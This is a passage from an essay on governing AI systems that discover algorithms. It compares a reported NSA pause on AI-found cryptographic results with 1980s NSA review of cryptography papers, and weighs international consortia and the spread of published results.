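Confining the system to a single institution might work for a matter of months. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right, the pause used up almost two-thirds of the American lead, at least in this field.

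Even a short delay can help a lot in cryptography, because defenders can use it to replace weak systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the middle of 2027. Once everyone has moved, confinement can end, because attackers can do little with a weakness in the old mathematics except read messages they have already recorded.

Cheaper AI training is different because nobody can issue a patch that makes a faster kernel harmless. A delay therefore helps only if people use the time for something else, such as making AI systems safer. Goldwasser's argument about scrutiny also applies poorly here, because trying to speed up a kernel doesn't test whether faster AI is safe in the way that trying to break a code tests whether the code is safe. Her doubts about containment do apply, since a better algorithm is as easy to copy as a proof.

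### Reviewing cryptography papers around 1980

The NSA tried something similar in the 1970s, when it had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography in the United States until academics began to publish their own. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the most important advance, a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could hear. They had used no secret material, but the NSA still regarded the technique as classified.

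Many researchers thought that weak commercial cryptography was a threat to the country, while the NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt the published methods, making their messages harder for American intelligence to read. According to The Encryption Compendium, the NSA asked Congress for a law to limit publication but didn't get one.

In the summer of 1980, the NSA tried to intervene at an earlier stage. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recounts that the agency's director, Admiral B. R. Inman, wrote two letters to the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA cipher. The NSA had decided that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. It suggested that Adleman and Rivest contact the agency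 about funding the work instead.

These letters are a closer parallel to control over objectives than the later arrangements, because the NSA was reacting to a choice of problem before it had any results to read. Funding also gave it a gentler method than a ban, since a researcher who takes an agency's money may accept its conditions on publication.

In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send their finished cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the author could refuse. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. He had received a secrecy order a few years earlier when he tried to patent a cipher device, though the government soon withdrew the order.

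In December 1980, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, examined public cryptography alongside secret patents and the rules on nuclear weapons. American law treats some nuclear information as "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. A similar rule for algorithms would be an extremely strict form of confinement, because it would cover even people who had never used the system.

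Voluntary review did not keep cryptography secret. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on ciphers by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, and the company agreed. But an outside reviewer had already received a copy and passed it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists other sources of conflict with academics, including NSA review of material for open meetings and limits on contact with foreign visitors. The government also tried to control the export of encryption software in the 1990s but eventually dropped most of those controls.

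The comparison favours confinement in one respect. In 1980 anyone with the right training could do cryptography with a pencil, and those who did were spread across many universities. By 2026 the NSA could apparently halt much of the leading AI-assisted work by speaking to three companies. This should remain true only while few organisations have models good enough for the work, which may not be long given Reuters' estimate of a 90-day gap.

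Some of the same drawbacks have returned, however. One source told Reuters that the government might classify non-American cryptographers' own work and then bar them from reading it. AI companies employ researchers from all over the world, so a clearance rule would exclude many of the people best able to judge a finding.

### A single project or a "CERN for AI"

An international consortium might avoid handing control to one country's security agency. People have called for a "CERN for AI" since at least 2017, when the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested one in the New York Times. People use the phrase for very different ideas. Some mean a public laboratory with enough computing power for research that companies neglect. Such a laboratory would be one more operator alongside the existing ones.

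In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on development elsewhere and share the benefits.

MAGIC would cover general systems and let narrow ones develop freely, so a narrow discovery system like AlphaTensor would remain outside it. This seems a mistake if the aim is to control the pace of AI. Suppose that member states enforced the ban by limiting how many operations anyone outside the consortium could use to train a model. If a narrow system found an algorithm that did the same training with half the operations, outsiders could build models that had previously needed twice the limit. The members would then have to halve the limit to restore its effect. A consortium of this kind would therefore have good reason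 to bring discovery systems inside it, or at least to control their AI-relevant objectives.

Some have also called for a single national project. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans.

The main objection to all such projects is that they concentrate power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made this argument in a 2024 essay for the research organisation Forethought on whether there should be just one Western project. Several competing projects can check one another, because none is far ahead and each has an interest in exposing the others' abuses. Merging them removes that check and gives whoever controls the merged project abilities that nobody else has. Hadshar and Davidson therefore leaned against centralising, even though it could reduce racing between American companies.

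Their essay concerns general AI, which could do many things for its owner. A system that can only find algorithms gives its owner much less direct power, but it could still help the owner pull ahead. An institution that found a new 1% saving every month and kept them all secret would, after five years, pay about 55% of what a rival with no savings paid for the same work. Real rivals would find many of the savings themselves, which would narrow the gap, but confinement is meant to deny them the tools to do so.

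Code-breaking is a more worrying example. An institution that alone knew how to break a common cipher could read other people's messages for years without anyone noticing. The rule that the NSA is reportedly considering, a first look at significant findings, would put an agency that eavesdrops in that position. The NSA is also responsible for protecting American systems, and its December warning suggests that it takes this seriously. But outsiders could not check which job took priority for a particular finding.

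A consortium could spread this power among its members. If each had a vote and could read the whole log, a government that distrusted the others would have the motive and the means to object. This would make it easier to find the independent votes that a supermajority rule needs. Members would be less likely to object to AI-relevant objectives, because they would probably all want cheaper AI, and distrusting each other would give them no reason to reject a saving they all share.

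### Results that leave the institution

CERN deals with distrust by being open. Its founding convention forbids work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. A discovery system run on those terms would give no member a secret advantage. But it would also make every useful algorithm available to every AI developer in the world, so confining the system to one institution would not limit who could use its discoveries.

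Some results are easy to take outside the institution that produced them. The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google is a formula with four terms, and Google published it. Anyone with a data centre can try it, although it may perform less well on workloads unlike Google's.

People outside the institution can also improve on the results it publishes. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications used complex numbers, which ordinary neural networks don't need. In June 2025, a month after the announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a more widely usable version that needs only rational numbers. They did this without Google's involvement, by applying a change of basis to AlphaEvolve's method, the same sort of step that an operator could use to disguise a forbidden tensor. The new version is still unlikely to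 transform AI, because applying it once to a large matrix saves only one multiplication in 49 compared with Strassen's method, and the extra additions may cancel the gain.

Ideas for building discovery systems spread in the same way. *GPU Kernel Scientist*, also from June 2025, describes a system that uses language models to choose a kernel, design experiments and rewrite the code. It was designed for unfamiliar chips with little documentation, and the only feedback it needs is the finished program's running time. Keeping AlphaEvolve inside Google would not have prevented this work, whether or not it borrowed anything from AlphaEvolve.

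An institution could publish its successes but keep the methods secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic findings. Secrecy slows imitators but doesn't stop them, because knowing that something is possible is a useful hint, as it was for AlphaEvolve in the search for Nikodym sets. The companies may have withheld the exact dates of their discoveries for a similar reason, since the dates would give rivals some idea of how capable a model has to be.

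An institution with sole use of the system would need a policy on releasing results as well as on access. It could publish cap sets and circle packings immediately and withhold anything that speeds up AI training. Results like a better numerical optimiser would be harder to decide on, because mathematicians and engineers would want them and AI developers could use them immediately. Withholding such a result would deprive many people of something useful, and would probably delay AI developers only until one of them found it independently.

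Google already publishes selectively. It released the scheduling rule and the matrix multiplication method in full, but for the Gemini kernel it described only the problem and the size of the saving, not the tiling rule. That rule would be worth the most to a competitor, so commercial secrecy may have slowed the spread of AI-relevant results more than any safety policy has, though it did not slow Google.
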